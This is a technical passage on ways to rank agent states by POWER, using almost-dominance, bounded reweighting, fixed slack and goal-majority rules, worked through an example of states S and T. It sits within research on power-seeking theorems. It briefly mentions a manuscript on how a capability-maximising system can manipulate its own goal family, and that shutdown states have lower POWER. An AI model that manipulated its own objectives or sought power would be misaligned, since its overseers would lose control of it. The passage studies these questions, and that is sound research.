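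$$P=\int_0^{0.854}\left(x-\frac{x^3}{0.729}\right)dx\approx0.182.$$

The contrary area has two parts. Between 0.854 and 0.9, S can still exceed the threshold but is less likely to than T. Above 0.9, only T can:

$$C=\int_{0.854}^{0.9}\left(\frac{x^3}{0.729}-x\right)dx+\int_{0.9}^{1}(1-x)\,dx\approx0.00225+0.005=0.00725.$$

As a check, $P-C$ is 0.175, which is the difference in POWER. The violation ratio is

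$$\varepsilon=\frac{0.00725}{0.00725+0.18225}\approx0.038.$$

$P$ is about 25 times $C$. By Leshno and Levy's theorem, every judge whose slope varies by a factor of 25 or less finds S at least as good as T. Anyone who ranks T higher must value improvements above 0.854 more than 25 times as much, on average, as improvements below it. One such judge counts only the goals with attainable value above 0.9, which make up a tenth of goals at T and none at S. Her view can make sense because nearly succeeding is worth very little for some goals, such as landing a spacecraft.

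The theorem doesn't cover every judge who prefers S. For example, a judge who sums $x^2$ over goals, as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests, is outside the class at every tolerance because the slope of $x^2$ is 0 at $x=0$.

She can disagree with the ranking of other pairs even when their violation ratio is smaller than that of S and T. Suppose one state gives every goal an attainable value of 0.01, while another gives one goal in 5,000 a value of 1 and the rest 0. The first state almost-dominates the second with a ratio of about 0.019, half that of S and T. But the average of $x^2$ is 0.0001 in the first state and 0.0002 in the second, so she ranks the second higher.

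### More outcomes or a safer route

The ratio falls as the junction offers more outcomes, but it never reaches 0.

| Outcomes beyond the junction | $P$ | $C$ | $\varepsilon$ | $P/C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.109 | 0.0094 | 0.079 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.0073 | 0.038 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.324 | 0.0055 | 0.017 | 59 |
| No limit | 0.405 | 0.0050 | 0.012 | 81 |

With very many outcomes, nearly every goal has an outcome that is almost perfect for it, so S is worth about 0.9 for nearly every goal. Its value still can't exceed 0.9, and T's advantage above that level is always 0.005.

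Making S safer reduces $\varepsilon$ more than adding outcomes does. With three outcomes and a probability $\delta$ of the dead end, the contrary area is $\delta^2(3-\delta)/4$, which shrinks roughly with the square of $\delta$. Reducing $\delta$ from 10% to 5% lowers $\varepsilon$ to about 0.009, which is lower than any number of extra outcomes could achieve. Reducing $\delta$ to 1% lowers $\varepsilon$ to about 0.0003.

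### What happens when we square attainable value

Squaring each attainable value preserves the order of the values, so first-order comparisons don't change. But the violation ratio rises from 0.038 to 0.074, and $P/C$ falls from 25 to about 12. With the fifth power, the ratio is 0.24. Above about the 8.6th power, the ratio exceeds 1/2, which means that T has the higher mean.

Squaring changes which judges count as extreme, but not any judge's preference between S and T. A judge who takes the plain average of attainable value has a utility with constant slope on the original scale, so every tolerance includes her. On the squared scale, her utility is $\sqrt{y}$, whose slope has no upper limit near 0, so every tolerance excludes her. The reverse holds for the judge with utility $x^2$, whom every tolerance excludes on the original scale and includes on the squared scale.

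If we square the *rewards* instead, the dead end reduces the expected squared reward by a tenth, and $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.017. Squaring rewards changes the goals themselves, because an agent that maximises squared reward accepts different gambles. It also makes the goals harder to satisfy, which increases the value of having a choice. Squaring attainable value doesn't change any agent's behaviour, so we can't infer from behaviour which scale of attainable value to use.

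del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2018), in *Some indices to measure departures from stochastic order*, object to this dependence on scale and prefer three measures that any strictly increasing rescaling preserves. For S and T, these are:

- the share of percentiles at which T has the higher value, 14.6%;
- the smallest share of goals we must drop, from the top of T's list and the bottom of S's, for dominance to hold, 10%;
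- the chance that an independent draw from T's distribution exceeds one from S's, 32.5%.

The drawback of these measures is that they ignore how much better or worse one value is than another. A rule that accepts any pair scoring below a fixed limit on one of them can also fail to be transitive. If one distribution almost dominates a second, and the second almost dominates a third, the small violations in each comparison can add up, so that the first and third no longer score below the limit.

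No unanimity rule can be both independent of the scale and more permissive than first-order dominance. Suppose the rule's class contains a judge with a continuous, non-constant utility function. We can stretch the scale so that nearly all the rise in her utility happens in a narrow band around some threshold $t$. She then behaves almost like a judge who cares only about exceeding $t$. If stretching never changes the rule's rankings, they must also satisfy that threshold judge. This holds for every threshold, so the rule requires first-order dominance.

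Anyone who uses almost-dominance therefore has to choose a scale. Müller and Wiesel make this choice explicit by including a benchmark function $g$ in their general definition. At the loosest setting, $\kappa=1$, their rule compares averages of $g$. This means comparing POWER if $g(x)=x$ and average squared value if $g(x)=x^2$, but the definition leaves the choice of $g$ open.

### What happens when we split an outcome

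Suppose T's outcome comes in two variants, such as the same room with a clock hand pointing up or down, and a modeller lists them as separate states that the agent can choose between. If their rewards are independent, T's value is the larger of two draws, which has a mean of 2/3. S still has the higher mean, 0.675, but $\varepsilon$ rises to 0.43. With three variants, T first-order dominates S.

The comparison also changes when every outcome is split equally, not just T's. With two variants of each of the four outcomes, $\varepsilon$ is 0.10, and with five it is 0.43. With six variants of each, the agent has 18 final states to choose from beyond the junction and six beyond T, yet T has the higher POWER, 0.857 against 0.853. A finer description gives T a nearly perfect variant for most goals, so the extra choice beyond the junction adds little, while the risk of the dead end still reduces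 S's value by a tenth.

POWER has the same weakness, so almost-dominance doesn't create the problem. First-order comparisons of menus are safer here, since a menu with more outcomes still has more after we split every outcome into the same number of variants.

### Measuring value as a probability of success

A natural way to address the problem of scale is to define attainable value as the probability of success. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), each goal is a desired event and its value is the probability of that event. Values then stay between 0 and 1, which prevents "utility monsters", goals with values so large that they outweigh all the others. *A Fair Objective* gives the same reason for measuring capability as a discounted probability.

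This answers the squaring objection, because squaring a probability of success does not give the probability of success at the same goal. It also makes the slope limit easier to understand. A limit of 25 means that no percentage point of success is worth more than 25 times any other.

The first cost is that success has to be all or nothing. To see how much this matters, suppose each outcome counts as a success for a goal with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the dead end never does. T then achieves a share $p$ of goals with certainty. S achieves a share $1-(1-p)^3$ of them with probability 0.9. T is ahead by 0.1 on a share $p$ of the sorted values, and S is ahead by 0.9 on the next $p(1-p)(2-p)$, so

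$$\frac{P}{C}=9(1-p)(2-p).$$

For very demanding goals, with $p$ close to 0, this is about 18 and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.053. At $p=1/2$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.129. If nine outcomes in ten count as successes, $\varepsilon$ slightly exceeds 1/2, and T has the higher mean. The scale is now fixed, but the result still depends heavily on where we draw the line between success and failure.

The second drawback is that a meaningful scale doesn't determine how to value its steps. Raising the chance of success from 0.9 to 1 might matter more than raising it from 0.4 to 0.5, and the reliability preference in *A Fair Objective* implies that it does.

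The axioms for capability in *A Fair Objective* do not require a probability either. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, note that these axioms determine capability only up to a monotone transformation, the kind of change that alters $\varepsilon$. *A Fair Objective* describes its choice of the simplest form as pragmatic.

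### Counting only the differences that goals can detect

Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem of splitting. We take every set of final outcomes that excludes the dead end as a goal, which corresponds to $p=1/2$. If we split T's outcome into two variants and include goals that contain only one of them, $\varepsilon$ rises from 0.129 to 0.4.

We can avoid this by treating two outcomes as the same if they have the same reward under every goal. Splitting the room in two then changes nothing if no goal depends on the clock hand. If some goals depend on it, the effect grows with their share. With uniform rewards, for example, if the two variants have independent rewards under a tenth of goals and equal rewards under the rest, the ratio rises only from 0.038 to 0.047.

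Empowerment counts differences without regard to goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct cases in which the control interface with the most empowerment therefore gives a person vast influence over details irrelevant to every goal, while another interface would let her attain any goal she might have.

They also used random one-step environments to compare empowerment with capability-based power and with how much a person's behaviour reveals about her goal. The measures agreed on the best state only about half the time, even with such extreme cases excluded.

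Goals can also require a *finer* description of states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the examples of never entering a certain room and eating an apple after finishing the coffee. Both depend on the path taken, so we can express them as sets of states only if each state includes the history that led to it. One final outcome then becomes several, depending on how the agent reached it.

A drawback of this approach is that the choice of goals and their weights now determines how many outcomes there are. The analyst has to decide which goals to include instead of how finely to describe the world, and that choice is open to abuse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention a companion manuscript on how a system that maximises capability can manipulate the choice of its own goal family. An analyst comparing two states has no such incentive, but could still include many variations of the goals that one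 state happens to serve well.

### Estimating the ratio from sampled goals

We can rarely write down the value distributions of a realistic environment, but we can sample them:

1. Draw $N$ goals from the reference distribution.
2. For each goal, find the best policy from each state and record the two attainable values.
3. Sort the values at each state separately, giving $s_1\le\dots\le s_N$ and $t_1\le\dots\le t_N$.
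4. Add up the shortfalls of $s$ and divide by the total difference:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{\sum_i\max(t_i-s_i,0)}{\sum_i|t_i-s_i|}.$$

In the four-goal version of the example, S leads by 0.9 at two places in the sorted lists and falls short by 0.1 at the top, so the ratio is $0.1/1.9\approx0.053$. The method of Baíllo and colleagues computes the same number as $\tfrac12(1-\Delta/W)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in means and $W$ is the total area between the distributions.

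Sampling is another reason to prefer almost-dominance to strict dominance. Baíllo and colleagues explain that no sample can establish strict dominance, because any pair of distributions that has it generally has pairs without it arbitrarily close by. A sample can, however, provide evidence that the violation is below some positive limit.

Their method for finding such a limit is the bootstrap, which involves drawing many new samples from the original one, recalculating the ratio for each, and taking the value that 95% of the results don't exceed. Using the same goals for both states gives matched pairs, not independent samples. Baíllo and colleagues say that similar convergence results hold for matched pairs as long as the two values aren't perfectly dependent, but each resample should then keep the pairs together.

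For S and T, the standard error of the estimate is about $0.2/\sqrt N$ by a large-sample approximation, or 0.006 with 1,000 goals and 0.002 with 10,000. This comparison is fairly easy because about 15% of goals have values above the crossing point at each state. In simulations with 1,000 to 50,000 draws, Baíllo and colleagues found that the test needed larger samples when the distributions crossed in a thin upper tail. If S had only a 1% risk of the dead end, about 1.5% of goals would have values above the crossing point, or about 15 in a sample of 1,000.

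A small estimate can therefore come with a much larger upper limit. Baíllo and colleagues compared the hourly wages of 6,100 women and 9,249 men in their twenties working full time in Spain. The estimated violation of men's wage dominance was about 0.0007, but its 95% upper limit was 0.047.

They also recommend keeping both $\Delta$ and $W$, which are 0.175 and 0.1895 for S and T. The ratio alone doesn't show how far apart the distributions are, and it becomes unstable when they nearly coincide. Turner and colleagues' bound implies that neighbouring cells in Harris's mazes have almost equal POWER for a far-sighted agent, so ratios estimated from a modest sample could be mostly noise.

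Sampling more goals won't correct the error from a planner that misses the best policy. If the planner found only 95% of the attainable value at S but all of it at T, where there is nothing to choose, the estimated ratio would converge to about 0.088 instead of 0.038. This kind of error is likely to be largest at states with complicated options.

### A tolerance for power

The ratio of 0.038 depends on the two states and the reference distribution. We choose the tolerance we compare it with separately, and Baíllo and colleagues complain that the literature often doesn't clearly distinguish the two. Convention isn't much help in choosing a tolerance. *deep-significance* (2022), a tool for comparing neural networks with a related score, suggests a threshold of "0.5 or lower", but for the ratio used here, a threshold just below 0.5 would amount to comparing means.

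We can't get the number from Leshno and Levy's proposed experiment or the later study of 400 subjects either. Both are about how people value extra money. To judge power, we have to decide how much extra attainable value matters at different levels, and a person's attitude to losing 1,000 dollars tells us little about that.

Violations can also occur at different points on the scale. In the million-dollar example, the violation is at the bottom, because the objector cares only about the first dollar. The objectors to S care mostly about the top. The violation ratio doesn't reflect this difference, but people might not treat the two cases alike. Even for money, estimates may be specific to one kind of decision. For example, Baíllo and colleagues mention a method by Huang and colleagues that applies only to insurance deductibles.

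It isn't clear whose choices an experiment on power should study. For a single agent that doesn't know its goal yet, there is a strong case for comparing plain averages, and any tolerance well below 1/2 would be needlessly strict. A lower tolerance makes more sense if the goals belong to different people, or if we want a ranking that people with different ideas of power could all accept.

We could then set the limit directly, for example by deciding that no percentage point of attainable value is worth more than ten times any other, which gives a tolerance of 1/11, or about 0.091. S passes easily with three outcomes and narrowly with two, but fails if we describe every outcome twice as finely. Attainable value always lies between 0 and 1, so the limit applies to the same range in every comparison, unlike a limit on the utility of wealth over longer and longer horizons.

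Or we could report that S ranks higher for everyone whose slope varies no more than 25-fold, and let readers decide whether that includes them. That works for a single pair, but to rank many states consistently, we would have to use the same tolerance, scale and description of the outcomes for every comparison.

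## Relaxing the demand that every goal agree

When we sort the attainable values at each state, we lose track of which goal each value belongs to, and this can hide disagreement between goals. Suppose T has a twin that always leads to a fifth outcome with an independent reward. The twin has the same value distribution as T, so every rule for comparing value distributions treats the two states as equal, even though almost every goal favours one of them.

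Goal-by-goal dominance compares S and T under the same goal each time, but a single goal can block a ranking. We can relax it in at least four ways without sorting: leave some goals out, limit how much the weights on goals may vary, allow a small shortfall under every goal, or count how many goals favour each state. Most of these ideas come from other fields. Their application to S and T follows from the definitions, as does any proof or figure below without a named source.

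### Leaving out some goals

The obvious goals to exclude are those that reward only one state. A goal like this can leave a state with a thousand outcomes unranked against a state with one possible outcome.

Menus show how much the exclusion achieves. Suppose there are $n$ final outcomes, and each goal gives a reward of 1 to some of them (its successes) and 0 to the rest. We keep only the goals with at least $m$ successes. Menu $B$ then dominates menu $A$ in exactly two cases:

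- $B$ contains every outcome in $A$.
- Fewer than $m$ outcomes lie outside $B$, so every remaining goal has a success inside $B$.

Otherwise, some outcome in $A$ lies outside $B$, along with at least $m-1$ others. A goal with just those $m$ successes favours $A$.

With 1,001 outcomes and $m=2$, a menu of 1,000 of them now dominates the menu that contains only the remaining outcome, as it should. But with 20 outcomes and $m=5$, a menu needs at least 16 outcomes to dominate anything it didn't dominate before, and only 6,196 of the 1,048,575 menus are that large.

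The exclusion doesn't help with S and T. A goal that rewards all four outcomes equally doesn't single out any of them, but it favours T, which delivers the full reward for certain while S delivers nine tenths of it. S dominates T only if every remaining goal values T's outcome at no more than 0.9 times the best outcome beyond the junction. Meeting that condition means removing every goal that favours T, which is 32.5% of the goals in the reference distribution. Some of these strongly favour T's outcome, while others are nearly indifferent among the outcomes, so only the risk of the dead end separates S from T.

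Excluding goals has a further drawback, because two goals can favour one state while their average favours another. Suppose one state lets the agent choose between outcomes 1 and 2, and another leads to outcome 3. One goal gives the three outcomes rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6, and a second gives them 0, 1 and 0.6. The state with the choice is better under both goals. But an agent that cares equally about the two goals has average rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so it does better with outcome 3. If the class contains the two goals but not their average, we can't use dominance over the class to infer which state is better for this agent.

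Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, finds a similar gap in the economics of information. In Wang's example, a decision-maker learns what she has to decide and then chooses one of two sources to consult. For each decision of a certain type, the better of the two is at least as useful as a third source. But if she must use the same source for two such decisions, the best average she can get from either of the two is 29/80, compared with 2/5 from the third. Wang closes the gap by comparing sources on bundles of decisions as well as single ones. The equivalent for goals is to include every average of the goals in the class.

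Whether a goal singles out one state also depends on how finely a modeller describes the world. If she splits T's outcome into two variants, a goal that rewards both no longer singles out one state, although an agent with that goal would behave as before.

Somebody has to decide which goals are too extreme, and they must base that decision on something other than the two states we are comparing. A designer who plans to give a robot one of twenty tasks can list them. The people who share a building can say what they want to use it for. If we know nothing about the agent, nobody is in a good position to decide which goals to exclude.

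Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a related complaint about theorems that assume little or nothing about the designers of artificial agents. He argues that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will actually make. Restricting the class to goals that designers might plausibly choose would meet this objection, but the ranking would then hold only for those goals. The restriction should also be the same for all pairs of states, since unanimity is transitive only over a fixed class.

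### Limiting how much the weights can vary

Instead of excluding goals, we can require S to have at least as much POWER as T under many distributions over goals, all fairly close to the reference distribution. Let $w(R)$ be the density of a new distribution relative to the reference, so that $w(R)=2$ means that goal $R$ counts twice as much as before. *Bounded reweighting* at factor $c\ge1$ considers every distribution with

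$$w(R)\;\le\;c\,w(R')\qquad\text{for all goals }R\text{ and }R'.$$

No goal's weight may then rise by more than $c$ times as much as any other's.

For states $s$ and $s'$, we can check all these distributions at once with two averages over the reference distribution:

$$\text{Gain}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(A_R(s)-A_R(s'),0)\right],\qquad \text{Loss}=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(A_R(s')-A_R(s),0)\right].$$

If the loss isn't zero, $s$ has at least as much POWER under every permitted distribution exactly when

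$$\frac{\text{Gain}}{\text{Loss}}\;\ge\;c.$$

The proof is the same as for Leshno and Levy's theorem, with weights on goals in place of slopes. The permitted distribution least favourable to $s$ gives each goal that favours $s'$ $c$ times the weight of each other goal. The difference in POWER then has the same sign as $\text{Gain}-c\cdot\text{Loss}$, which is negative exactly when $\text{Gain}/\text{Loss}$ is below $c$.

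For S and T, let $M_3$ be the best of the three rewards beyond the junction. For a given $M_3$, S's gain over T, averaged over T's uniform reward, is $(0.9M_3)^2/2$. The mean of $M_3^2$ is 3/5, so the average gain is $0.81\times0.3=0.243$. Subtracting the difference in POWER, 0.175, gives an average loss of 0.068. The ratio of gain to loss is about 3.6, so S has at least as much POWER as T under every distribution that reweights goals by a factor of 3.6 or less. At that limit, the goals that favour T make up about 63% of the total weight, up from 32.5%.

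Setting $c=1$ gives ordinary POWER. As $c$ grows without limit, the rule approaches goal-by-goal dominance, as long as the reference distribution assigns positive probability to every region of possible goals. For any fixed $c$ and reference distribution, the rule is transitive because it ranks one state above another exactly when that ranking holds under every distribution in a fixed set.

A factor of 3.6 isn't very large, since two people could easily differ by a factor of ten over how much some goal matters. A designer who works from a short list gives every other goal a weight of zero, which no finite $c$ allows. Light's reference-weighted dominance can handle zeros by capping each weight relative to the reference. With no lower limit on the weights, S passes if the cap is at most about 1.44. So S keeps its lead in POWER whichever 30% of the goals a designer removes, provided she doesn't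 change the relative weights of the others.

The next table shows how the ratio changes with the environment. The last column gives $P/C$, the corresponding ratio of areas between the value distributions.

| Outcomes beyond the junction | Chance of the dead end | Gain | Loss | Gain/Loss | $P/C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.203 | 0.103 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.243 | 0.068 | 3.6 | 25 |
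| 3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 6.0 | no limit |
| 10 | 10% | 0.338 | 0.019 | 17 | 59 |
| No limit | 10% | 0.405 | 0.005 | 81 | 81 |

Removing the dead end is enough to give S first-order stochastic dominance, but it raises the matched ratio only from 3.6 to 6. For a quarter of goals, T's outcome is still better than anything beyond the junction. Adding outcomes raises the ratio more, because with ten to choose from, the agent can usually find one nearly as good as T's. The earlier finding for value distributions was the opposite, with making S safer helping more than adding outcomes.

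### Why matching goals makes the violation larger

We can also express the loss as a violation ratio, by dividing it by the sum of the gain and the loss. For S and T this gives

$$\frac{0.068}{0.068+0.243}\approx0.22,$$

far above the 0.038 for their value distributions. The matched ratio is never the smaller of the two, provided that the state we are trying to rank first has at least as much POWER.

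To prove this, take any threshold $x$. If a goal has an attainable value above $x$ at T, then either its value at S is also above $x$, or $x$ lies between the two. Therefore

$$\Pr(A(T)>x)-\Pr(A(S)>x)\;\le\;\Pr(A(S)\le x<A(T)).$$

The contrary area $C$ is the integral of the left side over the thresholds where it is positive. The integral of the right side over all thresholds is the loss, because for each goal that favours T, the thresholds between its two values form an interval whose length is the shortfall. So $C$ is at most the loss.

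The difference in POWER, $\Delta$, equals both $P-C$ and $\text{Gain}-\text{Loss}$. The two violation ratios are therefore

$$\frac{C}{2C+\Delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\text{Loss}}{2\,\text{Loss}+\Delta}.$$

If $\Delta\ge0$, the function $x/(2x+\Delta)$ never falls as $x$ rises, so the matched ratio is at least as large. (If $\Delta<0$, both ratios are above 1/2 and the inequality reverses, but neither would justify the ranking anyway.)

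Any pair that passes bounded reweighting at factor $c$ therefore also passes almost-dominance at tolerance $1/(1+c)$. The converse fails for S and T at any factor between 3.6 and 25. If we trust the weights on goals but disagree about how much each level of attainable value is worth, we can use the ratio from the value distributions. If we are unsure which goals matter, we need the matched ratio, because the weights might shift towards the goals that favour T.

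### Allowing a fixed shortfall

A different relaxation lets S fall short of T under any goal, as long as the shortfall never exceeds some fixed *slack* $\delta$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the smallest slack at which $s$ passes against $s'$ is

$$\delta(s,s')=\max_R\left[A_R(s')-A_R(s)\right].$$

This doesn't require a distribution over goals. It also has a geometric meaning. Let $H(s)$ again be the set of visit distributions available from $s$, including mixtures. If rewards can take any values between 0 and 1,

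$$\delta(s,s')=\max_{d'\in H(s')}\;\min_{d\in H(s)}\;\frac12\sum_x|d'(x)-d(x)|.$$

The quantity being minimised is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of states. So the required slack measures how closely an agent in $s$ can imitate the option at $s'$ that is hardest for it to imitate.

For given $d$ and $d'$, the goal with the largest shortfall gives a reward of 1 wherever $d'$ has more weight than $d$ and 0 elsewhere, so the largest shortfall is the total variation distance between $d$ and $d'$. In the definition of $\delta(s,s')$, though, the agent picks $d$ after learning the goal. By the minimax theorem, reversing that order doesn't change the result, because the shortfall is linear in the goal and in $d$, and each comes from a closed, bounded, convex set.

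T puts all its weight on an outcome that S never reaches. On the goal that rewards only this outcome, S falls short of T by 1, so ranking S above T requires a slack of 1, the maximum. T falls short of S by at most 0.9 on any goal, because S never yields more than 0.9. If the slack is at least 0.9 but less than 1, the rule therefore ranks T above S but not S above T, even though S is better for most goals and on average. This happens because the required slack depends only on the goal with the largest shortfall.

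Statisticians have a similar measure for *experiments*, which are sources of data whose distribution depends on an unknown fact. Le Cam's *deficiency* of one experiment relative to another is the smallest error with which someone can imitate data from the second using data from the first and, if they like, random choices. The error is the total variation distance between the distributions of the imitated and real data, in the worst case over the unknown fact. For example, suppose the fact is one of two possibilities, the first experiment reveals nothing about it and the second reveals it completely. The best imitation is to toss a fair coin, which gives a deficiency of 1/2.

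In *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016), Wang states a version of a theorem that Le Cam proved in 1964: the deficiency is the most that anyone could lose by having the first experiment instead of the second, over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. In the example, someone who wins 1 for guessing correctly succeeds half the time without information and always with it, so going without it lowers her expected payoff by exactly 1/2. Wang points out that without a common payoff scale, rescaling could make any positive loss arbitrarily large.

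Wang extends the result to sets of sources from which a decision-maker picks one after learning her problem. An agent in $s$ is in a similar position, since it picks a policy after learning its goal. The largest loss is the error in imitating mixtures of sources from one set with mixtures from the other. The slack for states similarly compares mixtures of policies.

A fixed slack is most useful for states that are close together. If two states can reach each other with certainty in one step, Turner and colleagues' bound of $1-\gamma$ on their difference in POWER holds even when the reference distribution puts all its weight on one goal. Each state therefore falls short of the other by at most $1-\gamma$ under every goal.

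But slacks add up along a chain. If $s_1$ falls short of $s_2$ by at most $\delta$, and $s_2$ falls short of $s_3$ by at most $\delta'$, then $s_1$ falls short of $s_3$by at most $\delta+\delta'$, which may be more than either. In a corridor with $\gamma=0.99$, each cell passes against its neighbours with a slack of 0.01. If the corridor has ten cells and the goal rewards only being at one end, an agent at the other end has an attainable value of $0.99^9$, so it falls short by about 0.086. The rule with a fixed slack of 0.01 is therefore not transitive.

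Deficiency also satisfies the triangle inequality but isn't symmetric, as *On statistical Calderón problems* (2019) notes. This makes it useful as a directed distance. For states too, it is safer to report the slack that each needs against the other than to accept every pair whose slack is below some limit.

### Counting the goals that agree

The last option is to rank S above T if it is better for a large enough share of goals. Given the best reward beyond the junction, $M_3$, T's uniform reward is below $0.9M_3$ with probability $0.9M_3$. The average of this is 0.675, so S leads for 67.5% of goals. (The figure equals the POWER of S only because T's reward is uniform.)

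Like the simple majority rule mentioned earlier, rankings by share can go round in a circle. Consider three states, U, V and W, each of which leads to three outcomes with fixed probabilities, and three equally weighted goals, each of which rewards one outcome. The attainable values are:

| Goal | U | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach outcome 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Reach outcome 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
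| Reach outcome 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

V is better than U for the first and third goals, W is better than V for the first and second, and U is better than W for the second and third. Each state is therefore worse than one of the others for two thirds of the goals, although all three have the same POWER and the same value distribution. Bounded reweighting treats them as equal at $c=1$ and leaves all three pairs unranked at any higher $c$.

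Requiring a larger majority only partly solves this. In a cycle of $k$ states, no goal can agree with all $k$ steps, so the share of goals that agree with a step is at most $(k-1)/k$ on average. A threshold just above two thirds therefore rules out cycles of three states but not of four, and any threshold below 100% still allows some longer cycle. Even without a cycle, the ranking may not be transitive. If 70% of goals favour A over B and 70% favour B over C, as few as 40% may favour A over C.

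Shares also don't measure how much is at stake. Suppose T's outcome is one of the three beyond the junction instead of a separate one. An agent in S can now get T's outcome with probability 0.9, so the slack that S needs falls from 1 to 0.1. The ratio of gain to loss doubles to about 7.4, but the share of goals that favour S falls from 67.5% to 60%. When T's outcome is the best of the three, T is slightly better because it avoids the dead end. These small losses count as much as large ones in the share.

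Turner and colleagues also compare states by counting, using permuted versions of goals. One state ranks above another if, whatever goal or distribution over goals we start from, at least as many permuted versions favour the first state as favour the second. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this gives every permuted version equal weight, although people may be more likely to specify some than others.

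*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a lower bound on the size of these majorities. Suppose that whenever A is better than B, $n$ different permutations make B better than A, and never produce the same version twice. Then at least $n$ times as many versions favour B as favour A. For example, whenever T's outcome has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of any of the three outcomes beyond the junction makes the junction better than T. The junction therefore has a majority of at least three to one.

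S loses this guarantee because of its 10% risk of the dead end. If a goal gives the four outcomes rewards of 1, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, T is better under all 24 permutations of those rewards, since S can't yield more than 0.9. Permutation majorities therefore leave S and T unranked.

Requiring the majority to hold for every starting goal blocks the cycle above. If we replace the three goals with ones that each reward every outcome except one, all three majorities reverse, so U, V and W are unranked. But the rule still isn't transitive. A state that gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 2/3, 0 and 1/3 differs from U by swapping outcomes 1 and 2, and from V by swapping outcomes 1 and 3. It therefore ties with both, even though U and V don't tie with each other.

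Turner and colleagues point out that pairwise majorities need not hold jointly. In their environment, most permuted versions of a distribution give shutdown less POWER than a second state, and most give that second state less POWER than a third. The two majorities may not contain the same versions, so there may be no majority for the whole ranking.

### Common units for different goals

The strict rule doesn't require us to compare one goal's values with another's, but some of its relaxations do.

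| Relaxation | Common unit across goals | Weights on goals | Transitive at a fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out goals | not needed | not needed | yes |
| Bounded reweighting | needed, roughly | needed, roughly | yes |
| Fixed slack | needed | not needed | no |
| Share of goals | not needed | needed | no |

In bounded reweighting, changing a goal's unit has the same effect as changing its weight. Multiplying all of a goal's rewards by 2 doubles both of its attainable values, and therefore its contribution to the difference in POWER. Doubling the goal's weight would also double that contribution. The factor $c$ therefore covers uncertainty about both weights and units. If the weights could be wrong by a factor of $a$ and the units by a factor of $b$, S is safe as long as $a\times b$ is at most about 3.6, for example if each is at most 1.89.

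If rewards are independent and uniform, rescaling every goal so that the best of the four outcomes is worth exactly 1 leaves the matched violation ratio at 0.22. The size of the highest reward is independent of how the others compare with it, so the rescaling multiplies the gain and the loss by the same number. The violation ratio for the value distributions, however, rises from 0.038 to about 0.10. Other changes of unit matter much more. For example, multiplying the rewards of every goal that favours T by 4 would give T more POWER than S.

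Welfare economists face the same problem when a policy helps some people and harms others. If we can't compare one person's gain with another's loss, we can call a policy better only when nobody loses and somebody gains. This is the Pareto rule, which is much like goal-by-goal dominance with people in place of goals. If we can compare gains and losses exactly, we can add them up, which is like calculating POWER.

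In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) pointed out that many of our judgements require some comparison between persons, but not an exact one. He developed a continuum of assumptions between no comparability and full comparability. In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) describes Sen's model as a weighted sum of individual welfare with uncertain weights. We know only that the weights belong to some convex cone, which means that adding two permitted sets of weights, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another permitted set. One policy ranks above another if its weighted sum is at least as high under all permitted weights. This gives a partial order that ranks more pairs than the Pareto rule.

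Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. We don't need a precise scale to answer. Suppose Nero gained one unit of welfare and a million others each lost one. The fire then made things worse overall unless a unit of Nero's welfare counts for more than a million times as much as a unit of the average Roman's.

Bounded reweighting has the same form when there are finitely many goals. Weight vectors whose entries differ by at most a factor of $c$ form a convex cone, and we require one state's weighted sum to be at least as high as the other's for every such vector. Hedden and Nebel (2024) provide a precedent for treating goals like persons by applying the framework of social choice theory to comparisons along several dimensions.

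The evidence for rough comparisons between persons doesn't carry over to all goals. Pivato argues that people already compare the welfare of different minds when they remember their past selves or choose between possible future ones. Someone who has lived in a city first as a student and later as a parent can similarly judge how well it served her goals at each stage. Nobody has such experience with a goal that assigns an independent random number to every state. For such goals, the common unit is a convention of the model, and $c$ shows only how far we can change that convention before the ranking fails.
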